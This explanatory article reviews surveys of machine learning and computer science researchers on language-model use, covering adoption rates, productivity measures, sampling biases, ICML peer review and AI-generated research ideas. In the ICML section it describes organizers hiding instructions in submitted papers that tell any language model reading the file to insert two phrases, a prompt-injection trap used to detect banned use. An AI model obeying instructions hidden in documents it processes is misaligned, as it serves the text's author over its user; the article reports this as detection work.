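# Surveys of machine learning and computer science researchers on language model use in their work

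## What AI researchers do and what the surveys ask them

Since 2023, universities, AI companies and independent evaluators have surveyed researchers in machine learning and computer science about how they use language models in their work. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. A language model is a machine learning system trained on text that answers questions and writes prose or code. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A coding agent is a language model set up to write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input.

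People are interested in these surveys partly to learn whether language models save work, and partly because of a possible feedback loop. If language models make the people who build AI more productive, better models arrive sooner, and those models may help even more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking that process and rates staff surveys among the most feasible. But surveys are easy to misread, because two surveys on "AI and productivity" may differ considerably in what they asked and whom.

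### One research project, step by step

Ines, an invented example, is a doctoral student who trains small language models. She wants to know whether a model learns arithmetic better if its practice problems run from easy to hard. She spent some weeks choosing this question from a dozen ideas, since she had enough computing power to test only two and had to judge which were most likely to work. A language model can suggest ideas, criticize hers or rank them. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

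The researcher then reads earlier papers, because another group may already have answered her question. If nobody has, she still needs to know which earlier method hers has to beat. A language model can find papers, summarize them and explain an unfamiliar technique. It can also invent papers, so she has to open the ones it cites.

Ines next needs experiment code that loads the arithmetic problems, sorts them, trains the model and scores it, along with a working copy of the best earlier method (the baseline) for comparison. Coding agents do this kind of work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about research that relies heavily on AI agents, lists surveying literature, rebuilding baselines and processing data as the phases that take most calendar time and that agents handle well. Its speed figures, though, come from programmers and customer-support staff who were not doing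 research.

Training runs need specialized processors, and Ines shares hers with the rest of her department. Her job waits a day in the queue, then runs for two days, crashing once. A language model doesn't shorten the queue, but an agent can start runs, watch the logs and restart a failed job. Chan and colleagues note that data on how well this works remain limited.

Ines then has to interpret the results. The sorted problems gave a score two points higher, which could be a real effect, luck in a single run, or a bug that let test problems leak into the training set. Language models are useful for plotting results and spotting patterns across runs, but she decides whether to believe the difference. If she doesn't, she goes back to the code.

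If the effect holds, she writes a paper, and a model can draft passages or fix her grammar. She submits it to a conference, whose organizers ask her to review several papers by other people. A model could summarize those papers or draft her comments, but this use is more contentious. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) notes that the US National Institutes of Health has come out against using language models in grant reviewing.

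AI has also added new tasks to researchers' work. Chan and colleagues' list of activities for tracking researchers' time includes writing instructions for an AI assistant, reviewing its output and debugging its behavior. A questionnaire that covers only the older tasks would miss the hours Ines spends on these.

### How research differs from software development

Ines writes code most days, but her work differs from a software developer's, so findings from the large literature on developers may not apply to her. A developer at a bank adds to a program that colleagues will maintain for years, while Ines may run a script twice and delete it. The developer usually knows what the finished feature should do, but Ines runs experiments because she doesn't yet know what the right output is. She may also wait three days to learn whether a change worked, whereas the developer can often test one within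 minutes.

It is hard to say in advance whether researchers or product developers gain more from AI. Throwaway code in a small, new project is easy for a coding agent because nobody has to maintain it later, which favors researchers. But researchers need time to check for mistakes, because a mistake in experiment code may produce a plausible number and a false finding instead of the crash or complaint that tends to reveal one in product code.

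The amount of coding in the job also matters. Suppose an agent makes coding five times as fast and changes nothing else. A developer who spends 70% of the week on code would finish the same work in 44% of the time (30 + 70/5), or about 2.3 times as fast overall. A researcher who spends 30% of the week on code would need 76% of the time (70 + 30/5), or about 1.3 times as fast. The two would therefore give very different answers to a question about how much the same tool improved their overall productivity. Kwa (2026) makes a related point about Anthropic's staff, that eight times more code is not eight times more research because coding is only part of the job.

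Many surveys don't separate AI researchers from other technical workers. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), a survey of software professionals, groups data scientists and machine learning engineers with people who build websites. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and gave its main figures for the two groups together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did publish a breakdown of the 349 technical workers it surveyed in early 2026, who included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers.

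The word "researcher" is also ambiguous. Of the published authors who told Liao and colleagues their field, 40% worked in computer science, and the rest worked in fields ranging from biology to the humanities. Not every computer scientist works on AI, either. A figure for "researchers" may therefore describe staff at an AI company, academic computer scientists, or scientists of every kind, and these groups may use language models differently.

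### The ladder of quantities

The questions in these surveys range from easy ones that reveal little about productivity to the one forecasters most want answered, which hardly any individual knows enough to answer.

The most basic measure is *any use*, or adoption, which is whether a person uses language models in research at all, as Ines does. *Frequency* is how often she uses them, and her answer depends on the task, daily for code and perhaps monthly for writing. *Share of work* is the portion of her work that involves a model in some way, which she puts at 60%.

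*Delegation* is the share of her work that she hands to a model and accepts with little or no checking. Her figure falls to 10% here, because she reads most of what the agent writes. People can disagree about how much checking delegation allows. When Anthropic asked its staff how much of their work they could "fully delegate", some respondents may have counted only tasks that needed no verification, while others may have included tasks that needed a light check.

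*Replacement* refers to whether a model could do the whole job of a given employee, such as an entry-level researcher. A model that could is called a drop-in replacement. Ines says no, because the agent that writes her code would not notice that an experiment was pointless. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic asked staff whether its model Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. Respondents can answer such a question about the model's abilities even if their own working week hasn't changed.

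*Speed gain* is how many times as long a person's current tasks would take without AI. Last month's tasks would have taken Ines two and a half months, so she answers 2.5. *Value gain* is how many times as valuable a person's total output is with AI as without it. Ines answers 1.3, because much of what the agent made for her last month was polished charts that she would otherwise have skipped without regret.

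*Research acceleration* is the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, at one company or in the field. Ines guesses 1.1 for her own laboratory, where the processors are as busy as before, and has no idea about the field. Knowing the correct value gain for every employee would not be enough to determine research acceleration, because AI can also change how a company organizes its work, and agents may contribute research that no particular employee produced. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore used the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the informative parts of that data from the public version.

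*Serial labor acceleration* falls between measures of the individual and measures of the whole company. It is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats it as one of the most relevant measures of how close AI research is to full automation, and treats a survey of employees, managers and leadership as one of the best current ways to estimate it.

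Ines's answers are consistent, and a headline writer could truthfully report that she uses AI for most of her work, that she trusts AI with a tenth of it, or that AI makes her two and a half times as fast.

### How to read the answers

All of a respondent's figures are *self-reports*, her own statements about use or productivity, and nobody timed her work. To estimate how AI affected her speed or the value of her work, she has to remember the month and also imagine it without AI. Chan and colleagues warn that people can overestimate these effects when the tool is new and underestimate them once they are used to it and expect more from it. People may also leave out a task that AI has taken over so fully that they no longer think of it as theirs. At Anthropic, respondents answered under their own names about their employer's product, and some questions went back a whole year.

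Usage records avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions, which show what people did with the model but not how the work would have gone without it. That comparison requires a *randomized trial*, an experiment that randomly assigns people or tasks to a group that uses a tool or a group that doesn't. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a variant in which participants were randomly assigned the older or newer of two Claude models and spent eight hours trying to make a training script run faster.

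Most of the surveys rely on a *convenience sample*, meaning people the surveyors could reach rather than a random selection from the whole group. METR found its respondents largely through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own staff's contacts. The *response rate*, or share of invited people who answer, was about 2% among those METR emailed. Liao and colleagues emailed 107,346 authors listed on Semantic Scholar, a search service for papers. About 1.6% clicked the link, and some of those declined to start. After the team discarded hasty or barely started questionnaires, 816 responses remained, less than 1% of the number emailed.

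A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who answer differ from those who don't. They may well differ here, because people with strong feelings about AI have more reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Experiments can have the same problem. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more and more software developers declined to join a trial because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably lowered the measured benefit.

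Some surveys also have small samples. By METR's count, the staff surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

The choice of average can also change a survey's main result. Suppose five researchers report value gains of 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 20. The *median*, the middle answer, is 1.5. The *mean*, the sum divided by five, is 5.2, and the answer of 20 accounts for nearly all of the difference. The *geometric mean*, the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, is about 2.5. METR sees a case for the geometric mean if people misjudge by a factor (half or double the truth) rather than by a fixed amount, but it presents medians first.

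### The main surveys

Several of the surveys below cover fields well beyond AI. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analyzed written accounts from researchers who program, most of them at US universities. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from Google, combined a survey of scientists with 15 million interactions with Gemini. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) did something similar for OpenAI with academics in seven fields, including computer science. A Chinese press report on that study, 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), gives the number surveyed as 251. The poll on Claude Mythos Preview went only to Anthropic's own staff, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says the poll was about self-assessed productivity.

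| Survey | Date | Population | Respondents | Central question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, published authors | Nov 2023 to Apr 2024 | Authors of research papers in all fields | 816 | How often do you use language models for each of six kinds of research task? |
| Eisty | 2025 | Researchers who write code | 527 written accounts | What did you use AI for, and how did you check the result? |
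| Anthropic | Aug 2025 | Its own engineers and researchers | 132 | How much of your work involves Claude, and how has your productivity changed? |
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Its own staff | Fewer than 20 | Could the model replace a junior machine learning researcher? |
| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Its own staff | 130 | How much more productive does the model make you? |
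| METR | Feb to Apr 2026 | Engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers | 349 | How much more valuable is your work because of AI? |
| Codreanu and colleagues, Google | Published Sept 2026 | Scientists across disciplines | Over 600 | How often do you use AI, and how much time does it save? |
| Liao and colleagues, OpenAI | Published Nov 2026 | Academic scientists on a ChatGPT research plan | 251 | How much does AI speed up your work, and will it speed up discovery in your field? |

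## How many researchers use language models, for which tasks, and who uses them most

In one large survey, about four in five published researchers had used a language model in their research by early 2024. In other surveys from 2024 and 2025, the share of users varied from 31% to 84%, largely because their questions and respondents differed. Only a few surveys give figures for computer scientists, and hardly any give them for people who work on AI.

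### Published authors in early 2024

Liao and colleagues emailed only researchers who had published at least one paper and claimed a profile page on Semantic Scholar, whose staff verify such claims. Most of the answers arrived in January 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release and nearly two years before they presented the work at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2025.

Respondents described their field in their own words, and the team sorted 635 of these descriptions into four groups: 257 in computer science, 152 in the social sciences and humanities, 132 in natural science and engineering, and 94 in biology and medicine. The computer science group included related areas such as education technology, and the team did not count machine learning separately.

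The questionnaire measured how often researchers used language models for six kinds of task, on a six-step scale from "never" to "very frequently". *Information seeking* includes searching the literature, and *editing* includes fixing grammar and clumsy sentences. *Ideation and framing* means developing ideas and shaping an argument, and *direct writing* means having a model produce text. The other two categories were *data cleaning and analysis* and *data generation*, such as making synthetic data.

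Of the 816 respondents, 660 (81%) had used a language model for at least one of the six tasks. For information seeking, 49% used one at least occasionally, and 45% did for editing. Most never used one for data cleaning and analysis (69%) or for data generation (73%). The most common specific use was rewriting text to fix grammar or awkward phrasing, which almost half of all respondents had done. At the time, respondents used language models mostly to prepare manuscripts, and much less to produce the results reported in them.

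The survey had no category for programming, which is a serious gap for readers interested in computer scientists. Ines, the hypothetical doctoral student, would have had to decide whether a script that sorts arithmetic problems counts as data cleaning. Some respondents still mentioned code in their written answers. One now wrote most code with AI help, often small scripts to connect other programs. The 69% who never used a model for data work may therefore include people who used one for code every day.

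Computer scientists did not use language models significantly more than researchers in other fields, but they were more comfortable telling peers about their use and had fewer ethical concerns. Their comfort averaged 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.52 in the social sciences and humanities and 3.37 in biology and medicine. If discomfort leads researchers in other fields to underreport their use, any true lead for computer scientists is smaller than the one measured in surveys.

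Liao and colleagues also compared how often different groups used models. Field was one of five characteristics they tested.

| Characteristic | Makeup of the sample | Difference in frequency of use |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 61% White, 39% non-White | Non-White researchers higher (average 2.68 against 2.06) |
| Native language | 62% English, 38% other | Non-native speakers higher by 0.51 points for editing; no significant difference for other tasks |
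| Research experience | 11% up to 3 years, 32% 4 to 10 years, 57% 11 years or more | Not significant |
| Gender | 79% men, 21% women, non-binary and other | Not significant |
| Field | 40% computer science, 60% other | Not significant |

They did not compare academia with industry.

The difference by race is hard to explain from these data. The team tested one characteristic at a time, so other differences between the groups could contribute. White respondents were more senior: about 62% had at least 11 years of experience, against about 46% of non-White respondents. But use did not differ significantly by experience, so seniority probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Native language is also an unlikely explanation, because the team found no association between it and race in this sample. Country might matter, but it was not one of the five characteristics tested.

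Liao and colleagues found no significant difference in use by experience, and they acknowledge this in the body of the paper, although their abstract lists junior researchers among the groups that report higher use. Only about 70 respondents had three years of experience or less, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. Junior researchers did see more benefit in the models.

### Why adoption rates disagree

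Adoption rates can vary greatly depending on how often someone must use generative AI to count as a user. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* cites a survey of postdoctoral researchers in which 31% said they used generative AI, and 60% of those users did so at least weekly. The adoption rate among these postdocs is therefore 31% if all users count, or about 19% (0.31 × 0.60) if only those who use it at least weekly do.

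Survey results also depend on whether they count only use for work. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 3,234 researchers in 113 countries in August and September 2025 for *Researcher of the Future* and found that 84% had used AI tools but only 58% had used them for work. Wiley, another publisher, surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and announced its result under the headline *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*. Elsevier's matching 84% includes people who had used AI only outside work, so it does not confirm any figure for use in research.

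Two surveys from 2024 differ even more. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) cites an Elsevier survey of 2,284 researchers, in which 31% had used generative AI for research activities, and an Oxford University Press survey of 2,345, in which 76% had used AI tools. "AI tools" is a much broader term that can include software without a language model.

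Elsevier also found that 37% of researchers had used AI for work in early 2024, less than half of the 81% that Liao and colleagues found at about the same time. The large share of computer scientists in Liao and colleagues' survey doesn't explain the gap, since they used language models no more than other respondents did. Users may have been keener to respond, but if the true rate among people on the mailing list were 37%, users would have had to be about seven times as likely to respond as non-users to produce 81%. That is conceivable because fewer than 1% of the people on the list responded, though the wording of the questions probably contributed too. Liao and colleagues asked separately about six kinds of task, which may have reminded people of uses that a single general question would miss.

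Estimates for individual tasks also differ between surveys. Almost half of Liao and colleagues' respondents had used a model to fix grammar or phrasing. In another 2024 survey of 1,711 publishing academics, which Kousha and Thelwall also cite, the most common uses were translation (13.5%) and proofreading (13%). Both surveys covered people who publish papers, and language help ranked near the top in each, but the estimates of how common it was differ by a factor of three or more.

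The best evidence of growth comes from Elsevier, which asked researchers about AI use twice. In *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, it reports that the share who had used AI for work rose from 37% to 58% in about a year and a half. Liao and colleagues' 81% and Wiley's 84% are a poor measure of growth over the same period because they come from different populations and different questions. Elsevier's figures cover every field and vary by country. In China, for example, 69% of researchers had used AI for work. Differences between countries might explain some of the gap by race that Liao and colleagues found.

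### Computer scientists in later surveys

Computer scientists stand out more clearly when the question is about code. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, asked scientists who program how often they used generative AI for it. They recruited in July and August 2025 through mailing lists, online groups for research programmers and emails to 18,851 University of Michigan employees. Of the 868 eligible respondents, nearly all at US universities, 760 answered this question. The most common answer was "sometimes". The number who used AI most of the time or always was about the same as the number who had never tried it or had stopped using it.

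The written accounts that Eisty analyzed come from the same questionnaire, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Each account describes one specific use of AI, so the accounts can show what researchers use it for, but not how many use it.

O'Brien and colleagues found a markedly higher proportion of frequent users in computer and information science than in other fields, but only 57 respondents worked in that field. The survey used a convenience sample, and even with a random sample of 57 people, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

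Computer scientists were also among the most likely to choose tools made for programmers. Across all fields, 77.5% of users relied mainly on a general chat tool, most often ChatGPT, and 14.4% on a developer tool such as GitHub Copilot. Only 17 of 609 people named Claude Code or Cursor, the tools on the list closest to coding agents. Coding agents have improved so much since the summer of 2025 that this figure is probably out of date.

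An earlier survey by one member of the same team suggests that the way researchers use AI to code can vary by field. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, surveyed 199 Michigan researchers in May 2024. All of them already programmed with language models, so the survey gives no adoption rate. Most respondents used a chat window instead of a tool inside their code editor. Chat use was especially common in the life sciences and less so in engineering and computer science. In 14 follow-up interviews, researchers described working in several programming languages they knew only slightly, and using a model instead of the manual to find the right function. Computer scientists who know their main language well may need less of that kind of help.

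Wiley's 2024 survey collected 4,946 responses in August and September of that year, according to *Wiley study identifies emerging AI research applications* (2025). Shein (2025), in *AI Usage By Researchers Varies Depending on Their Career Phase*, reports that 44% of computer scientists in the survey were inclined to adopt AI early, compared with 38% of respondents in medicine. These percentages describe attitudes to new technology. The share who use AI could be far higher, since it also includes people who adopted it late.

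Language models favor certain words, so papers themselves also provide evidence of their use. Kousha and Thelwall cite an estimate that 17.5% of computer science preprints (papers posted before peer review) contained text that AI had modified, compared with 6.3% of papers in Nature journals. They also found that the share of computer science publications with "underscore" in the title, abstract or keywords rose by 3,580% between 2022 and 2024, more than in any other field.

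A word's growth rate depends on how rare the word was at the start, so a high rate doesn't show that a field uses language models the most. Use of "underscore" rose by 3,300% in mathematics, but only 1.26% of mathematics papers used it in 2024. In environmental science its use rose only about fifteenfold, but it appeared in 3.84% of papers. Word counts also can't distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one that it edited, or from one whose author has picked up a fashionable word.

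If computer scientists do use language models more, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) suggests that part of the reason may be their greater exposure to AI, which may also make them more confident using it, but it does not separate these explanations. Liao and colleagues found no difference by field, and the later findings don't entirely contradict them. Their six categories left out programming, where O'Brien and colleagues later found that computer scientists used models more. The evidence from papers is harder to reconcile with Liao and colleagues' result because it concerns writing, which they did ask about.

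### Machine learning reviewers in 2026

The most detailed recent figures for AI researchers cover only peer review and come from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest conferences. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who had reviewed papers for the conference or overseen the reviewing. The survey received 1,486 responses in July 2026, from about 7.5% of the people in those roles. That response rate is low, but well above the rate in Liao and colleagues' survey.

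Reviewers had worked under one of two rules. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Overall, 50.5% of reviewers had used a model, including 91.5% of those who reported working under the permissive rule and 22.5% of those who reported working under the ban.

The 50.5% therefore depends heavily on how many reviewers the organizers placed under each rule. Of the non-users who explained their choice, 61.7% said they were following the policy, so many of them might have used a model if allowed. The 91.5% may be too high for machine learning researchers in general, because reviewers could state a preference in advance and many in the permissive group had asked to be there. Of the 16,824 reviewers the organizers asked, 33.9% preferred the permissive rule, 16.2% preferred the ban,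 and the rest accepted either.

Reviewers who used a model did so mostly to edit their own text (73.8%), understand the paper (66.5%) and look into related work (37.5%). Reading and editing were also the most common uses in Liao and colleagues' survey two and a half years earlier. Under the permissive rule, some reviewers also used a model to check whether a paper was technically correct (40.7%), which the rule did not mention, and to identify strengths or weaknesses (14.8%), which it forbade.

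Area chairs, who manage the reviewers and recommend which papers to accept, had no specific guidance on language models, and 46.9% of them had used one. They mainly used models to edit text and combine several reviewers' views. Only 16.7% of those who described their use mentioned using a model to understand the paper.

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, Pangram classified only 48.2% of reviews as human-written. This suggests that AI contributed to about half of these reviews, though only 22.5% of reviewers reported breaking the ban. Some of the gap may come from errors by Pangram or from grammar checkers, which the ban allowed and some of which may now use language models. But the survey may also have undercounted rule-breakers, because they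 had reason not to admit it, even anonymously, and Kim and colleagues did not invite those whom the organizers had caught.

The organizers had caught them by hiding instructions in the papers for any language model given the file to include two particular phrases in its answer. The phrases turned up in about 1.5% of reviews under the ban and 2.9% under the permissive rule. This trap misses most use, since 91.5% of the permissive group reported using a model. If it catches the same fraction of users under both rules, use was about half as common under the ban, or around 47%. That is close to Pangram's result, but the assumption is weak because people who break a ban may use models differently from people who have permission.

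Estimates of AI use under the same ban range from 1.5% to about half, depending on the method. Where a rule or social pressure discourages AI use, self-reports probably understate it. Most of the other surveys here covered uses that no rule prohibited, so they may understate use less.

### Do junior researchers use models more?

There is weak evidence that junior researchers use language models somewhat more than senior ones. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, students were the most frequent users and research software engineers the least frequent, though there were only 21 research software engineers. The correlation between years of programming experience and frequency of use was −0.12, so experience accounts for less than 2% of the variation. In Wiley's survey, 39% of early-career researchers were inclined to adopt AI early. Neither result is specific to AI researchers, and Liao and colleagues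 found no significant difference.

Students may use language models more because they do more hands-on work. A student who writes code every day has more chances to use a model than a supervisor who spends much of the week in meetings. This may matter in surveys about work in general, but it can't fully account for what O'Brien and colleagues found. They surveyed only people who program and asked how often they used AI when programming. Students reported more frequent use even on this measure, which would count a professor who programs once a month, always with AI, as a more frequent user than a student who programs daily and uses AI half the time.

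Liao and colleagues found no significant difference by experience in how comfortable researchers were telling others about their use. This does not support the idea that junior researchers worry less about colleagues' disapproval because they have less of a reputation to protect. They could even worry more, since a student who needs a job may have more to lose than a professor with a permanent post. Senior researchers did have more ethical concerns about some uses, which might lead them to use language models less, whatever their colleagues think.

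Help with English explains some use of language models, but not why junior researchers would use them more. In Liao and colleagues' survey, non-native English speakers used models more for editing, but not significantly more for any other task, including direct writing. The team also found no link between native language and experience. *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (2025) describes tentative gains in research impact from generative AI, particularly for authors outside English-speaking countries, which is some evidence that language help matters to authors' careers. That benefit would apply to professors as much as to students.

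A better explanation may be that experienced people need less help. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, less experienced programmers used AI slightly more often, which is consistent with using it to make up for missing skills. Among people at ICML who had not used a model, 30.5% of area chairs and 12.2% of reviewers said they did not need one, and some cited their expertise or an established routine. Area chairs are probably more senior on average, but the difference may also reflect the different work they do and the fact that many reviewers could cite a ban instead.

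Experience may affect which tool researchers choose more than whether they use one. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, people who mainly used developer tools had a median of nine years of programming experience, compared with six for people who mainly used chat tools. A survey that counted only ChatGPT users would therefore make senior researchers look more reluctant to use language models than they are.

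The ICML survey could offer a cleaner comparison of students and professors, because both review papers under the same rules. Doctoral students made up 37.0% of its respondents and faculty members 32.9%. Kim and colleagues compared how carefully users at different career stages checked a model's output and how it affected their reviewing, and found mostly similar answers. But they did not publish the share of students or faculty who used a model.

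### Academia and industry

There is even less evidence on whether AI researchers in companies use language models more than those in universities. Williams (2025), in *One in three corporate researchers have yet to use AI tools*, reports that a third of the corporate researchers in Elsevier's 2025 survey had not yet used AI in their work. Elsevier's overall figure implies that 42% of all researchers had not, so corporate researchers seem somewhat more likely to have used it. But the survey covered researchers in all fields, so this difference may not hold for AI researchers.

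Industry researchers made up 15.1% (about 220) of the ICML respondents who gave their position, but Kim and colleagues did not publish a separate rate of use for them. METR's 2026 survey and Anthropic's staff survey also do not provide comparable adoption rates for AI researchers in universities and companies.

A survey now under way, LLM-ARCo (Large Language Models in Academic Research and Coding), may fill part of the gap on seniority. Ansgar Scherp posted an invitation to a machine learning discussion group on March 6 (*How Are Researchers Using LLMs?*, 2026) and also sent it to a mailing list of the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference, which many computational linguists attend. According to the consent page, *Investigating the Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research and Coding*, participants must have at least a bachelor's degree and one published paper in English.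 The survey covers coding and other research tasks, and it records respondents' years of experience and number of publications.

Recruiting through these groups should reach many people who work on AI, but may also attract people with an unusual interest in language models. Scherp posted a last call for participants on April 21, 2026, and no results were publicly available as of early December.

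## Literature search, ideas and writing: what researchers report and what tests show

Researchers who search the literature with language models say they have to check almost everything the models produce. AI-generated research ideas did well in an early test in 2024, but results since then have been less favorable. Papers and peer reviews show more signs of AI use than authors and reviewers report, though some of that gap has innocent causes.

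### Literature search

*From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight researchers who use language models in their academic writing. Four were computer scientists, of whom three were doctoral students and one was a faculty member.

Researchers' accounts fit a common pattern. A researcher gives the model a question or a few papers she already knows, and it suggests more papers. She checks that these exist and fit her topic. The model then summarizes the ones she keeps, and she compares the summaries with the papers. Finally, the model drafts or polishes her text, and she checks that the meaning hasn't changed. She may repeat these steps several times before she finishes the section.

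The first check catches invented papers, and one interviewee does it by pasting each suggested title into Google Scholar. The second catches summaries that mix the model's interpretation with the paper's actual claims. The third catches citations that get attached to the wrong claims during rewriting. For example, a researcher might cite one paper for the finding that sorted practice problems help small models and another for the finding that they don't help large ones. A language model that merges the two sentences may attribute both findings to the first paper. A title search would not reveal this mistake because both papers are real.

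Some tools make checking quicker. One interviewee valued NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user supplies, because it links to the relevant place in the paper. But interviewees often spread their work over several tools, and some opened new chats to stop earlier text from influencing later answers. As a result, they had no lasting record of which claims they had already checked.

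Missed papers are harder to catch than invented ones, because a title search shows whether a suggested paper exists but not which papers the model left out. If the model omits the one paper that already reports a researcher's experiment, the researcher could lose months repeating it, with no sign in the answer that anything was missing. The interviewees also complained that many suggestions were on topic but few were useful for their particular question.

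Eight people, all of them users, described these problems, but a sample that small can't show how common the problems are. They were also using models from 2025. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed developments through June 2026 and concluded that AI does well on tasks grounded in retrieved documents but remains unreliable at judging novelty. A model that can cite only papers it has retrieved can't invent citations, but it can still misdescribe the papers.

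In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) restricted AI agents to a database of papers published through 2025 in four areas of AI research and had them write research proposals. They compared each proposal's references with those of papers that people published in 2026. The overlap was about 26% as large as the overlap among the human papers.

This gap probably overstates how much the agents missed, because an agent planning a different project has good reason to cite different papers. When given a topic, four of the six models drew on a more varied literature than the human authors did, in some cases three times as varied. This fits the interviewees' complaint that it is easy to find papers on a topic but hard to find useful ones.

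### Research ideas

Researchers differ in how much they use language models to develop ideas. *ResearchCube* (2026), a study of a tool for developing research ideas, describes how its 11 participants already used AI. One, who works on language agents, discusses ideas with Gemini and GPT and has them evaluate those ideas. Another asks ChatGPT to comment on rough ideas but doesn't rely on it to produce them. A third has a model organize fragmented ideas, yet says she doesn't use AI for ideation. Others might count that as ideation, so survey figures for this task depend on how respondents define it.

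The best-known test of AI-generated ideas is now mainly of historical interest, because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-processing researchers $300 each to write a project proposal. All the proposals were for new prompting methods, which are ways to word or structure a model's instructions. On each of seven topics, an agent built on Claude generated 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the remaining ideas, which numbered only about 200.

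A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing would not reveal their source. 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which proposals came from AI. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but neither difference was significant.

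The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked their ideas in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The agent beat ideas that researchers produced on request within ten days, which may be much weaker than the ideas they would choose to spend a year on.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it, without knowing its source. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the papers blind.

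| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

In the follow-up, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures, and their early advantage disappeared. The AI ideas also ended up lower on all four, but with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, these final differences were not significant when each idea counted once. The follow-up therefore doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

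#### Why a high rating is weak evidence

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work. In Si and colleagues' study, some wrote that a project would be good enough to publish if the experiments succeeded, and scored it on that assumption. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, or that it cost too much to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that the proposal reviewers had overlooked.

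Reviewers can also give a proposal credit for planned work that is never done. Six of the AI ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge a model's output, but the researchers carrying out the ideas used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. This explains only a little of the drop, because the result held when Si and colleagues removed all six ideas.

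In the 2024 experiment, the overall score correlated with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers disagreed a good deal. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half sorted them the same way 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The same test on reviews of finished conference papers gave 72%.

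Generating many ideas can make this problem worse. If Ines asks for a hundred ideas and keeps the one that sounds best, she selects partly for a good idea and partly for a persuasive description. The more ideas she generates, the more likely one is to sound much better than it is.

#### Results from 2026

In the newest comparison, reviewers preferred human work. Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was small for presentation (58 against 63) and much larger for expected success (50 against 71).

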